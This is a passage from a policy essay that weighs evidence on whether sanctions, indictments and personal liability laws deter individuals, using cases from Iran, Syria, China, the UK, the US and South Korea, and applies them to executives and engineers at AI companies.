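The UN Security Council first listed people in Iran's nuclear and missile programs in Resolution 1737 of December 2006, which froze the assets of 12 people, including managers at the Natanz enrichment plant. Resolution 1747 added 15 more in March 2007. The Council wanted to get Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and to make the program harder to supply. Neither resolution banned travel. The Council asked governments to be vigilant and to tell the UN when listed people entered their territory. In 2008 it imposed a mandatory travel ban on only five people.

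Iran kept enriching uranium, going from a few hundred running centrifuges when the Council passed the first resolution to about 19,000 installed by late 2013. Its government evidently still valued the listed scientists, some of whom went on to bigger jobs. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, whom the Council listed in 2007, became head of Iran's atomic energy organization in 2011. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, also listed in 2007, founded a new military research body in 2011.

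Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a 2015 deal, after the US and EU had cut its oil exports and shut its banks out of international payments. Those measures hurt the whole economy and are a much likelier cause of the deal than a few dozen managers losing their foreign accounts. The listings may have helped constrain the program, since the same resolutions covered the companies that bought its equipment, but nobody can separate out the effect of listing individuals. Negotiators also used the listings in bargaining, and the deal set out when names would come off. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the deal, though Iran, Russia and China say the restored sanctions are legally invalid.

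Fakhrizadeh's new body was the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research, known by its Persian acronym SPND. In March 2019 the US listed 14 people and 17 entities linked to it. This time American officials were open about wanting to influence people who weren't on the list. They said they wanted to make it hard for SPND to recruit and to make the listed scientists internationally "radioactive", and they addressed young Iranian researchers in particular.

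Reporters asked twice how a listed scientist could get off the list. One official said only that there was "a very high bar", and the other said that the relevant message was for scientists who might consider joining. Both answers make sense if the aim is to deter recruits, but they give the 14 people already on the list almost no reason to quit. Staff who hadn't yet been named had more reason to leave, and the officials urged them to do so, but SPND had employed as many as 1,500 people, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*, and the 14 listed were fewer than 1 percent of that number.

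The US imposed the 2019 sanctions after leaving the nuclear deal in 2018, while the deal was still in force and international inspectors kept reporting that Iran was complying with it. US officials acknowledged that the nuclear weapons work was in the past, as AFP's *US sanctions Iran nuclear researchers, warns of future work* (2019) reported. They argued that SPND was keeping the old team together so that it could start again. That may well have been true, but scientists have less reason to care whether their country complies with an agreement if they see colleagues punished while it is complying.

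No public data show whether SPND found it harder to recruit after 2019. It was still operating in May 2025, when the State Department listed three more Iranians connected to it. Even a drop in applications would be hard to attribute to sanctions, because young physicists in Tehran probably worry more about being killed than about missing a conference. Attackers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012 and Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi-Davani and other scientists in June 2025.

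### Syria's chemical weapons staff

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which inspectors then saw destroyed. On 4 April 2017 its forces attacked the town of Khan Sheikhoun with sarin, a nerve agent. Less than three weeks later, the US Treasury sanctioned 271 employees of the Scientific Studies and Research Center, the government agency that developed and made Syria's chemical weapons.

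Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that the US wanted to hold the whole regime accountable and deter the spread of such weapons. The listings named individuals, but the Wisconsin Project's *Treasury Takes Aim at Staff of Key Syrian Proliferator* (2017) concluded that they were meant to punish the center more than any individual's contribution. That February, the US and its allies had also tried to get the UN to blacklist the center itself, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution.

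Weapons experts expected the sanctions to achieve little. In *U.S. Penalizes Syrian Weapons Scientists after Sarin Attack* (2017), a Chemistry World article reprinted by Scientific American, John Gilbert, a former American inspection official, said that Syria or its allies could cover the employees' losses. He doubted that the sanctions would lead anyone to resign, "even if they were allowed to". Threatening engineers with sanctions would likewise mostly punish people who have no choice if their employer can stop them from leaving.

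The attacks continued, including a chlorine attack in April 2018 on Douma, a suburb of Damascus. Syria had also kept hidden weapons. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and in 2026 they found rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). There is no public record of any of the 271 employees trying to stop or expose the program. Some may have quietly resigned, but little is publicly known about most of them.

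The way the listings ended may matter more for future deterrence. On 30 June 2025 the US removed 266 of the 271 from its list when it relaxed its wider sanctions on Syria. Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep (2026), in *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad's Chemical Weapons Scientists?*, found no public explanation. They suggest the removals may have been a mistake made in haste, because President Trump's announcement that he would lift the sanctions had surprised his own officials, who then had six weeks to rewrite the rules. They want the US to restore the listings at once.

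The US kept 40 other Syrians on its sanctions list over chemical weapons, and Europe still lists some of the scientists the US removed. But the US did not remove the 266 in exchange for cooperation or evidence. In McGillivray and Smith's model, a country gets a fresh start when the offender loses power. Here the offender's weapons staff got one too. A scientist in another country could reasonably conclude that waiting for a change of government is better than resigning.

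Syria's new authorities have arrested 18 suspects from the Assad-era chemical weapons program, according to Daily Sabah's *Syria uncovers remnants of Assad-era chemical weapons program*. The Algemeiner's *Remnants of Assad's Chemical Weapons Program Recovered, Syrian Official Says* (2026) cites a Syrian official as saying that at least four of them were on European, British or American sanctions lists. Sanctions hadn't put them in custody, and the arrests became possible when the government that had protected them fell.

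### The EU's chemical weapons list

The EU created a separate sanctions regime for chemical weapons in October 2018. Earlier EU sanctions had mostly dealt with one country at a time. The new rules let the Council sanction anyone who makes chemical weapons, uses them or helps others use them, whatever their nationality. The Council presented the rules as a way to support the worldwide ban on these weapons.

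The first listings, in January 2019, covered five Syrians, the Syrian research center, and four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Two of the officers were suspected of poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, and the other two were the head of the GRU and his deputy.

Nineteen months later, in August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent from the same Novichok family. Journalists traced the attack to a team from the FSB, a different Russian service. That October, the EU added the FSB's director and five other Russian officials to the list. In May 2025, the EU listed three Russian military bodies over the use of chemical agents in Ukraine.

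The EU's sanctions may have constrained the Skripal suspects a little, since they can't easily work undercover in Europe again, although journalists had already published their real names. The Russian state also had other people to use. Chemical attacks might have been more frequent without the sanctions, but there is no sign in the record that the sanctions changed Moscow's policy.

### The five Chinese officers

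Governments can also charge a foreign official with a crime. An indictment requires evidence that convinces a grand jury. It also sets out specific acts, so the accused and the public learn much more from it than from most sanctions listings. But the defendant must be in the courtroom for a trial.

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of China's People's Liberation Army. Prosecutors accused them of breaking into the computers of five companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, and a trade union, partly to steal information useful to Chinese competitors. The US had never before charged officials of a foreign state with this kind of hacking. China denied the accusations and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues the two countries had set up the year before.

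China resumed discussions of hacking 16 months later. President Obama had signed an order in April 2015 that allowed sanctions for cyberattacks. By late August, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, American officials were telling reporters they might use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official ahead of him to negotiate. On 25 September 2015 the two presidents promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments.

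The security company FireEye then examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China and found that the monthly number had dropped from about 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. This drop is the best sign in any of these cases that behavior changed after a government punished named people.

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the commitment, so the commitment can't have caused all of it. The timing fits the indictment much better. In November 2015 Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post reported, citing current and former American officials, that the Chinese military had scaled back commercial hacking after the charges. John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's National Security Division at the time, also credits the indictment with getting China to negotiate.

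But in the same months, Xi was also running an anti-corruption campaign in the military and preparing to put its scattered hacking units under central control. Both gave him reasons to stop officers from stealing secrets for companies on the side, whatever the US did. FireEye listed these reforms as a cause, along with public exposure of the hackers and US government pressure.

Some of the hacking had also moved or become harder to see. Nakashima's sources said that commercial theft was shifting from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The ministry's hackers were generally more careful, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the commitment.

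The threat of sanctions on companies makes it harder to tell how much the indictment contributed to the commitment. The threat came much closer in time to the commitment, and sanctions would have hit businesses that China cared about, whereas the five officers risked little as long as they stayed at home. The indictment probably made the threat more believable by showing that American investigators could trace an intrusion to a particular person. If so, naming individuals helped mainly by proving the case against their government. For AI, that would be a reason to publish detailed evidence about who ordered a forbidden training run, even when no court could reach them.

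The improvement didn't last. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm with stealing from Siemens and other companies. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two more men, alleging that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security to break into dozens of technology companies. Relations had soured over trade by then, and China had less to gain from keeping the agreement. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued that month that the indictments had failed and might even have made the US look weak, because little happened to the people it accused.

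None of the five officers has stood trial. The US did catch Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer who tried to obtain jet engine secrets from GE Aviation, when he traveled to Belgium in 2018. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

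## Laws that make executives answer in person

A government can do much more to an executive who is subject to its laws than to an officer in another country's army. It can take the executive to court, ban them from running a company and, after a conviction, send them to prison. But it can also fine the company, which is usually easier, so the case for punishing executives depends on what that would achieve beyond a fine.

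### When a company fine is enough

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will want to prevent that harm whenever prevention costs less. It can use pay, promotion and dismissal to make its staff careful, and the government doesn't have to work out which manager was to blame. In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993), the economists Polinsky and Shavell showed that punishing employees as well adds nothing if the state can take no more from them than the company can.

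The state can usually take more from an employee than their company can. A company can withhold pay, but a dismissed employee can find another job, and a lawsuit can recover only what the employee owns. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, an accident would cost $1 million and the employee needs about $50,000 to take the job. The company could make that employee careful enough only if it could seize at least $939,000 from them after an accident. The state can jail people who don't pay a fine, so they may borrow from relatives to pay it. If that isn't enough, the state can threaten prison directly. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) also treated prison as a second-best penalty when the offender has too little money or a legal limit keeps fines too low.

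The company may also lack the money to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than $2 billion, even if it causes $10 billion in harm, so it takes too little care. The executive who took the risk may have left before the harm appears. An executive may also gain personally, for example by earning a bonus for a launch that is bad for the shareholders.

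Larger company fines don't solve all of these problems. Polinsky and Shavell found that once a company is liable for the full harm, making it pay more doesn't improve its control over its staff. Very large fines can make a company less watchful. Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm, such as an accounting partnership, may discourage its members from monitoring one another. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) pointed out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a company that investigates itself may also turn up the evidence that gets it fined.

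### A worked example

Suppose an executive at an AI company must decide whether to delay a release by three months to finish safety tests.

| Invented quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Harm if the AI model causes a disaster | $10 billion |
| Chance of a disaster without the tests | 2% |
| Chance of a disaster with the tests | 0.5% |
| Cost of the delay to the company | $60 million |
| Executive's bonus for releasing on time | $3 million |
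| Chance that a regulator discovers skipped tests | 50% |

The tests reduce the expected harm by 1.5 percent of $10 billion, or $150 million, so they are well worth the $60 million delay. A company that could pay for the whole disaster would want them, but one with only $2 billion to lose would save just $30 million by testing, so it would do better to skip them.

The executive loses $3 million by testing. If the law punished the executive after any disaster, testing would lower the chance of punishment by only 1.5 percentage points. To make testing worthwhile, the punishment would have to cost the executive more than $200 million ($3 million divided by 0.015), which very few people could pay.

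Polinsky and Shavell instead recommend punishing employees after an accident only if they took less care than the law required. An executive who ran the tests would then not be punished, and the punishment needed would fall to $150 million, which is still too much. But if the law punished the executive for skipping the tests, whether or not a disaster followed, a fine of just over $6 million would be enough, because the regulator has a 50 percent chance of finding out.

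Suppose an executive who skips safety tests would gain $3 million but have a 50% chance of paying an $8 million fine. Skipping the tests would cost the executive $4 million on average, so the executive runs them and pays no fine. California's SB 53 already penalizes large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, even if no disaster has occurred, but the company pays the fine.

The rule works less well if courts make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell warn that people who fear a wrongful conviction may take too much care or give up useful activities. An AI executive might delay a harmless product for months to have a better defense.

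### Who ends up paying

A fine doesn't deter an executive if somebody else pays it. Indemnification is when a company pays its executive's fines, damages or legal costs. If the company in the example promises to cover the $8 million, skipping the tests costs the executive nothing. If an insurance policy covers 90 percent, the executive's average cost is $400,000, still far less than the bonus.

Whether a company would promise to indemnify an executive depends on its own liability. A company that could pay for the whole disaster would lose $90 million on average by skipping the tests, so it has no reason to protect an executive who skips them. The company with only $2 billion would gain $30 million on average, which is more than the promise's average cost of $4 million. Polinsky and Shavell therefore accept indemnification and insurance only if the company and the employee are together liable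 for the full harm. The American AI laws alone impose far less liability than that, although victims might win damages separately.

Banning indemnification helps, but the company could respond by raising the executive's bonus. An extra $2 million would make skipping the tests worthwhile for the executive again, and the company would still profit. A much larger fine, a prison sentence or a ban from the industry would be harder to offset.

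Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, lets a company pay an officer's fines and legal costs if the officer acted in good faith. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Directors' and officers' insurance usually covers legal defense but excludes fraud established by a final court ruling, as well as fines that the law makes uninsurable. British law, by contrast, bars companies from paying their directors' criminal fines and regulatory penalties, and the Financial Conduct Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, forbids insurance against its own fines. Companies and insurers can still pay for lawyers under both systems.

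A penalty can also increase with the amount the person gained. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an Australian director who breaches the duty of care can owe a fixed maximum or three times the benefit obtained, whichever is greater, and a court can ban the director from running companies. A fine of three times the gain would deter someone who expects to be caught more than a third of the time. In the example, that fine would be $9 million.

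### Four ways to write the law

Laws that punish executives differ most in the mental state they require, meaning what the accused must have intended, known or disregarded. A law that requires knowledge protects executives who made honest mistakes, but also those who deliberately avoided being told about problems.

| Device | Example | What the authorities must prove | Maximum personal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
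| Signed certification | US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 906 | The executive knew that the report broke the rules | $5 million and 20 years in prison if willful |
| Liability by position | US food and drug law | The executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and didn't | One year in prison and a fine for a first offense |
| Duties assigned in advance | UK Senior Managers Regime | The manager didn't take reasonable steps in their own area | Unlimited fine and a ban |
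| Defying a regulator | UK Online Safety Act | The named manager didn't take all reasonable steps to make the company comply | Two years in prison |

### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds brought down the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no materially false statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, enforces this section through civil penalties and bans.

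Section 906 requires a second signature and makes false certification a crime. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the false certification was willful, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion, and all five of its former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. Scrushy said that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him of every charge. In a civil suit over the same fraud, where the standard of proof was lower, an Alabama judge later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Criminal cases based mainly on a false certification have been rare since.

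Certification may still make executives ask more questions before they sign. This effect is hard to measure because Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new audit regulator and changed many other rules at once, and some companies blamed the Act when they left American stock exchanges. Financial certification also relies on accounting standards that took decades to develop. An AI executive could sign a statement that the company had followed its safety framework, but a prosecutor would have trouble proving the statement false if the company had only promised "appropriate" testing.

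Sarbanes-Oxley also lets the SEC recover pay. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, section 304 requires the chief executive and finance chief to return bonuses and profits from share sales they received in the year after the faulty accounts were published, even if the misconduct wasn't theirs. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million although the SEC hadn't accused him of taking part in the fraud. A newer SEC rule makes companies listed on American exchanges recover excess bonuses for the three years before a correction, and it forbids them to reimburse the executive. These clawbacks leave the executive no worse off than if the bonus had never been paid, so breaking the rules still pays on average if the chance of discovery is only 50 percent.

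### Responsibility that comes with the job

An executive can be convicted under American food and drug law without knowing about the violation. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, the general manager of a small drug company in Buffalo that had shipped mislabeled and adulterated medicine. The jury had convicted him but couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty. The Court reasoned that customers couldn't protect themselves, so the law could put the burden on people who had a responsible share in the shipment.

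The Court explained the rule further in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and later in its Baltimore warehouse, and the government had written to Park about both. He said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and hadn't done so. Executives who were powerless to prevent a violation have a defense.

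Penalties have been heavier since then. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misbranding and agreed to pay $34.5 million between them, though none went to prison. Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an Iowa egg company behind a large salmonella outbreak in 2010, were each sentenced to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Prosecutors use the rule sparingly, partly because judges and juries dislike punishing people for violations they didn't know about.

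Park's case is the closer match for AI because he had a written warning. Regulators could make the rule fairer and easier to apply by sending the chief executive a formal notice of each serious safety failure. But the authority test would be hard to apply to an AI model's behavior. Someone at Acme could have had the warehouse cleaned, but AI developers don't always know how to remove a dangerous tendency from a model. They can decide not to release it, so it would be better to punish executives for the release decision than for the model's behavior.

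### Duties assigned in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because so many committees had shared the decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial companies. Each company must say in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators must approve people for the most senior roles.

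If the company then breaks a rule, the regulators look up the manager responsible for that area. They must show that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that job could reasonably have taken, but they don't have to prove that the manager was dishonest or knew about the breach. Parliament originally wanted managers to have to prove their own innocence, but the government dropped this idea before the regime began.

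The best example involving technology is Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Abarca was responsible for the outsourcing involved. The main supplier, Sabis, belonged to the same Spanish banking group as TSB and had told the bank that it was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the other main financial regulator, concluded that Abarca hadn't done enough to check whether that was true. In April 2023 it fined him £81,620, after a discount for settling. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines, about 600 times as much.

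An AI executive could fail in the same way by accepting a supplier's or internal team's word that a model was safe. Investigators knew who had the duty to check because TSB had written it down, but the White House accord does not assign that duty to any executive.

Abarca's case took five years, and the regulators have completed few others under the regime. In one of the first, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The bank also cut his bonus by £500,000.

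In July 2025, the government and regulators proposed changes to the regime, aiming to eventually halve its administrative burden. They want to give companies more time to fill vacant senior roles and to remove the rules for certifying less senior staff from legislation. The proposals keep the central idea that a named manager is responsible for each important area.

### Defying a regulator

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites that host users' posts to deal with illegal content and protect children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company commits an offense by failing to answer properly, that manager also commits one unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

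After a rebellion in the governing party, Members of Parliament added a second way to prosecute managers, which covers child safety. Ofcom must first issue a formal decision telling the company what to fix. If the company then fails to comply without a reasonable excuse, a court can convict both the company and any senior manager who agreed to the failure, knowingly allowed it or neglected to prevent it. A convicted manager can be imprisoned for up to two years.

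Executives get fair warning because the regulator tells them what to do before anyone can prosecute. A missed deadline is also much easier for a prosecutor to prove than an unsafe product. But the regulator has to discover the problem first, and a dangerous AI model might cause harm before the second warning arrives.

The first penalties under the Act were against companies. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its requests, and 4chan refused to pay. If 4chan's managers never visited Britain, a threat of prison would have had little effect on them either.

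Ordinary criminal law can also punish executives who mislead a regulator. *Law at the Speed of AI* recounts the case of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, who received three years' probation after a jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation and concealing a felony after a data breach. Prosecutors had to prove that he acted deliberately, but not that Uber's security had been inadequate. Similar charges could apply to an AI executive who hid a failed safety test from an investigator.

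### The New England bankers

The best evidence that personal liability changes executives' behavior comes from 19th-century New England. When a woman married, her property traditionally became her husband's, and his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that protected a wife's property, but only for new marriages. A bank president who had married before his state's law therefore had more to lose if his bank failed than one who married afterward.

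Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared New England banks run by these two groups between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

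Bankers didn't choose their wedding dates at random, and those who married later may have been younger or bolder. This is less likely to explain the difference in their behavior, because that behavior also depended on how much of the family's wealth was at risk, which youth alone wouldn't cause.

Personal liability could also have stopped bankers from making useful but risky loans. Koudijs and colleagues tested this by checking whether about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census used steam power, which required a large upfront investment. Manufacturers were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, but whether local bankers had married before or after the law changed made no difference, so bankers' caution doesn't seem to have held back the adoption of steam power.

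These bankers risked losing money if their banks failed, rather than being fined for breaking a safety rule, and directors' insurance didn't exist yet. Many of them could also judge a loan themselves, whereas the head of an AI company relies on specialists. The study supports the general idea that people take fewer risks when their own wealth is at stake, but it doesn't show how much effect a modern fine would have on executives with lawyers and insurance.

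### South Korea's workplace deaths

South Korea offers a more direct test with its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022 and targets business owners and senior managers. If a worker dies and the company lacked the required safety measures, owners and managers face at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), according to The Korea Times' *Ensuring workplace safety* (2024). The law first covered larger construction projects and workplaces with 50 or more employees, and expanded in January 2024 to workplaces with five to 49. Workplaces with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

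South Korea's rate of fatal workplace accidents had been falling for two decades before the law, from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021, according to *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022). A further decline after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence by itself that the law worked.

Because the law was phased in, researchers could compare enterprises it covered with those it did not yet cover. Park, Woo and Lee did this in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, using national statistics for 2017 to 2023. Their method, difference-in-differences, tests whether the covered group improved more than the other group after the law began. They found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths. They found a decline in occupational disease in construction, but many such diseases take years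 to develop, so a law that had been in force for two years is an unlikely cause.

The study covers only the first two years. Since then the yearly death toll has barely moved, until a sharp fall in 2026.

| Period | Deaths in the labor ministry's count |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 644 |
| 2023 | 598 |
| 2024 | 589 |
| 2025 | 605 |
| January to September 2025 | 457 |
| January to September 2026 | 366 |

The fall in 2023 is weak evidence that the law worked, because deaths fell by 34 at small workplaces, which the law didn't yet cover, and by only 12 at the larger ones it did. Kim (2024) reported that the ministry avoided crediting the law at the time.

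The 2025 figures match the law's coverage more closely. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* (2025) reports that in the first nine months, deaths fell 6 percent at workplaces with 50 or more employees and rose 24.5 percent at those with fewer than five, which are exempt. Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026) reports that average yearly deaths at small workplaces also fell, from 371 in the two years before the law reached them to 345 in the two years after. The small-workplace figures seem to include exempt businesses, because the one for early 2026 matches the ministry's total for all workplaces with fewer than 50 employees.

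The pattern reversed in the first half of 2026. Deaths at the exempt businesses fell by 23.9 percent, while deaths at manufacturers with 50 or more employees rose from 28 to 57, partly because of a factory fire and an explosion (Kyunghyang Shinmun, *‘산재와의 전쟁’ 1년 만에…상반기 산재 사망자 수 ‘역대 최저치’*, 2026). The law can't directly explain the drop at businesses it exempts. The ministry credited the decline early in the year to more inspections of small and high-risk workplaces (The Korea Herald, *Workplace deaths hit record low in Q1, driven by small businesses*, 2026).

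Segye Ilbo's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나* reported that by September deaths at larger workplaces had also fallen, by 21.4 percent from a year earlier. Construction accounted for much of the total decline, and the number of insured construction workers had fallen for 38 months in a row. Construction starts had already dropped by about 24 percent in 2023 and another 6 percent in 2024, according to BizHankook. The ministry replied that the number of building sites had risen in 2026, so it still believed policy had had an effect.

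### A harsh law with light sentences

The Korean results may reflect how the law was enforced more than whether personal penalties work. The National Assembly Research Service reviewed all 1,252 cases from the first three years and found that investigators hadn't finished 73 percent. Courts acquitted 10.7 percent of defendants, about three times the usual rate. They suspended 85.7 percent of prison sentences, and the average fine was 72.8 million won (about $50,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. An executive who followed these cases could reasonably conclude that a death would bring a long investigation but probably not prison.

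Enforcement has since increased. Herald Business reported that the number of people indicted rose from 12 in 2022 to 185 in 2025, and that courts sentenced 100 people in 2025. If executives respond more to convictions than to the text of a law, the effect could come late, which could explain the fall in deaths in 2026. The extra inspections and the construction slump could also explain it.

After a fire at the battery maker Aricell killed 23 people in 2024, the trial court gave its chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, 15 years in prison, the heaviest sentence under the law. An appeals court cut this to four years in April 2026 (Eun Kang, *S. Korea*, 2026). The appeals judges found that the safety rules didn't clearly require emergency exits on floors without hazardous work, and they wouldn't punish someone for breaking a duty that no rule had spelled out. An AI executive accused of failing to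 take "reasonable" precautions would have a similar argument until regulators specified those precautions.

Park and Hahn (2024) used game theory in *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* to show that making managers more responsible for accidents doesn't guarantee fewer of them. Whether it reduces them depends on how much control managers have over what workers do.

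Evidence from Argentina suggests that making companies pay for accidents can reduce them without punishing any executive. Argentine employers with accident insurance were largely immune from lawsuits until the Supreme Court struck down the exemption in September 2004. *When Justice Meets Safety* (González, Szyszko and Jouliá, 2026) compared accidents at work with accidents on the way to work, which employers can do little about, and found that workplace accidents fell by 16 to 27 percent after the ruling. Some employers may have discouraged workers from reporting accidents, though deaths and serious injuries are harder to hide. Argentina isn't directly comparable to Korea, because it removed an almost complete exemption, while Korea added personal penalties to existing safety laws.

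*What Works?*, a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined 58 studies of corporate deterrence. New laws and punitive sanctions showed no consistent effect on their own. Combinations of measures showed the clearest results, and regular inspections together with industry education also looked promising. Few of the studies measured the effect of penalties on executives separately.

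South Korea is now moving toward company penalties. A new fine of up to 5 percent of operating profit will apply to companies where three or more workers die in a year. According to Segye Ilbo, President Lee Jae-myung said in October 2026 that punishing people after an accident has little effect and that the state should penalize missing safety measures before accidents happen. His reasoning matches the worked example above, but the new fine applies only after workers have died.

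### Paperwork and scapegoats

Critics say that executives who fear punishment will spend their time protecting themselves. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* described staff at Korean building sites preparing paperwork to protect their bosses. In a survey by the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, 73 percent of 222 companies said that the government's wider safety plan didn't help prevent serious accidents, most often because it put punishment ahead of prevention. Employers have an interest in saying so, but deaths didn't clearly fall before 2026, which gives their complaint some weight.

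British evidence is more favorable. The PRA evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, and about 95 percent of the companies it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior. However, they were answering their own regulator, and the evaluation couldn't show that fewer banks had broken the rules as a result. The government has also partly accepted the critics' point by planning to cut the paperwork.

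Some of that paperwork is useful. A written list of duties stops managers from blaming one another, and a record of who approved a release can help investigators. The paperwork becomes a problem when executives can avoid punishment just by keeping good files. AI regulators could guard against this by having an outside auditor repeat a sample of the safety tests instead of only reading the company's reports.

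The scapegoat objection is harder to answer. Abarca was the only person the regulators fined over TSB's failed move, although the chief executive and the board had also approved it. At Uber, Sullivan had told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the breach, but prosecutors never charged Kalanick. Both men had real responsibility for what went wrong, but in each case the person punished was one level below the chief executive.

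South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act was meant to stop executives at headquarters from neglecting safety spending while courts mostly punished plant managers. In February 2026, a court acquitted Jeong Do-won, chairman of the construction materials company Sampyo, in the law's first major case, which concerned a quarry collapse two days after the law took effect. A separate chief executive ran Sampyo's safety organization and its budget, and the court found no proof that Jeong had made the decisions that caused the collapse, according to Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*. Prosecutors have appealed.

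An AI company could appoint a chief safety officer who has the legal duty but no power to stop a release. Under the test from United States v. Park, that officer could claim to have been powerless, a defense that would not be open to the chief executive who set the release date. A law that assigns duties in advance could also hold the chief executive responsible by requiring the company to name whoever has the final say over a release.

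## Punishing engineers: who is responsible, and whether people go on reporting faults

An engineer usually has even less power over a release than a safety officer. A government that wanted to punish engineers would have to work out which of them was responsible. It would also need engineers to keep reporting technical faults, because that is how regulators and executives hear about many of them.

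### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote about the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a government's decision when so many people contribute to it. *What's my role?* (2024) applies the idea to AI in safety-critical systems, where developers, data suppliers, project managers and operators all affect the result.

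Suppose an AI company releases a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers. An engineer had shortened a safety test to meet a deadline, thinking another team would repeat the test. A manager read in a summary that the model had passed, and an executive relied on the same summary to approve the release. None of them knew the model was dangerous, so a prosecutor could convict nobody under a law that required such knowledge. If the law punished ordinary carelessness instead, the prosecutor could charge all three and might pick whoever was easiest to convict.

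Blame is especially hard to assign in software companies. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who pointed out that often nobody in a company is responsible for every development decision, and that separate groups of engineers write different parts of a program. In machine learning, a group of developers may also train a model many times with different settings before choosing a version. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make blame even harder to assign. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that neither the developer nor the user fully controls what an agent does, and that several agents can cause harm together.

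### Five outcomes in court

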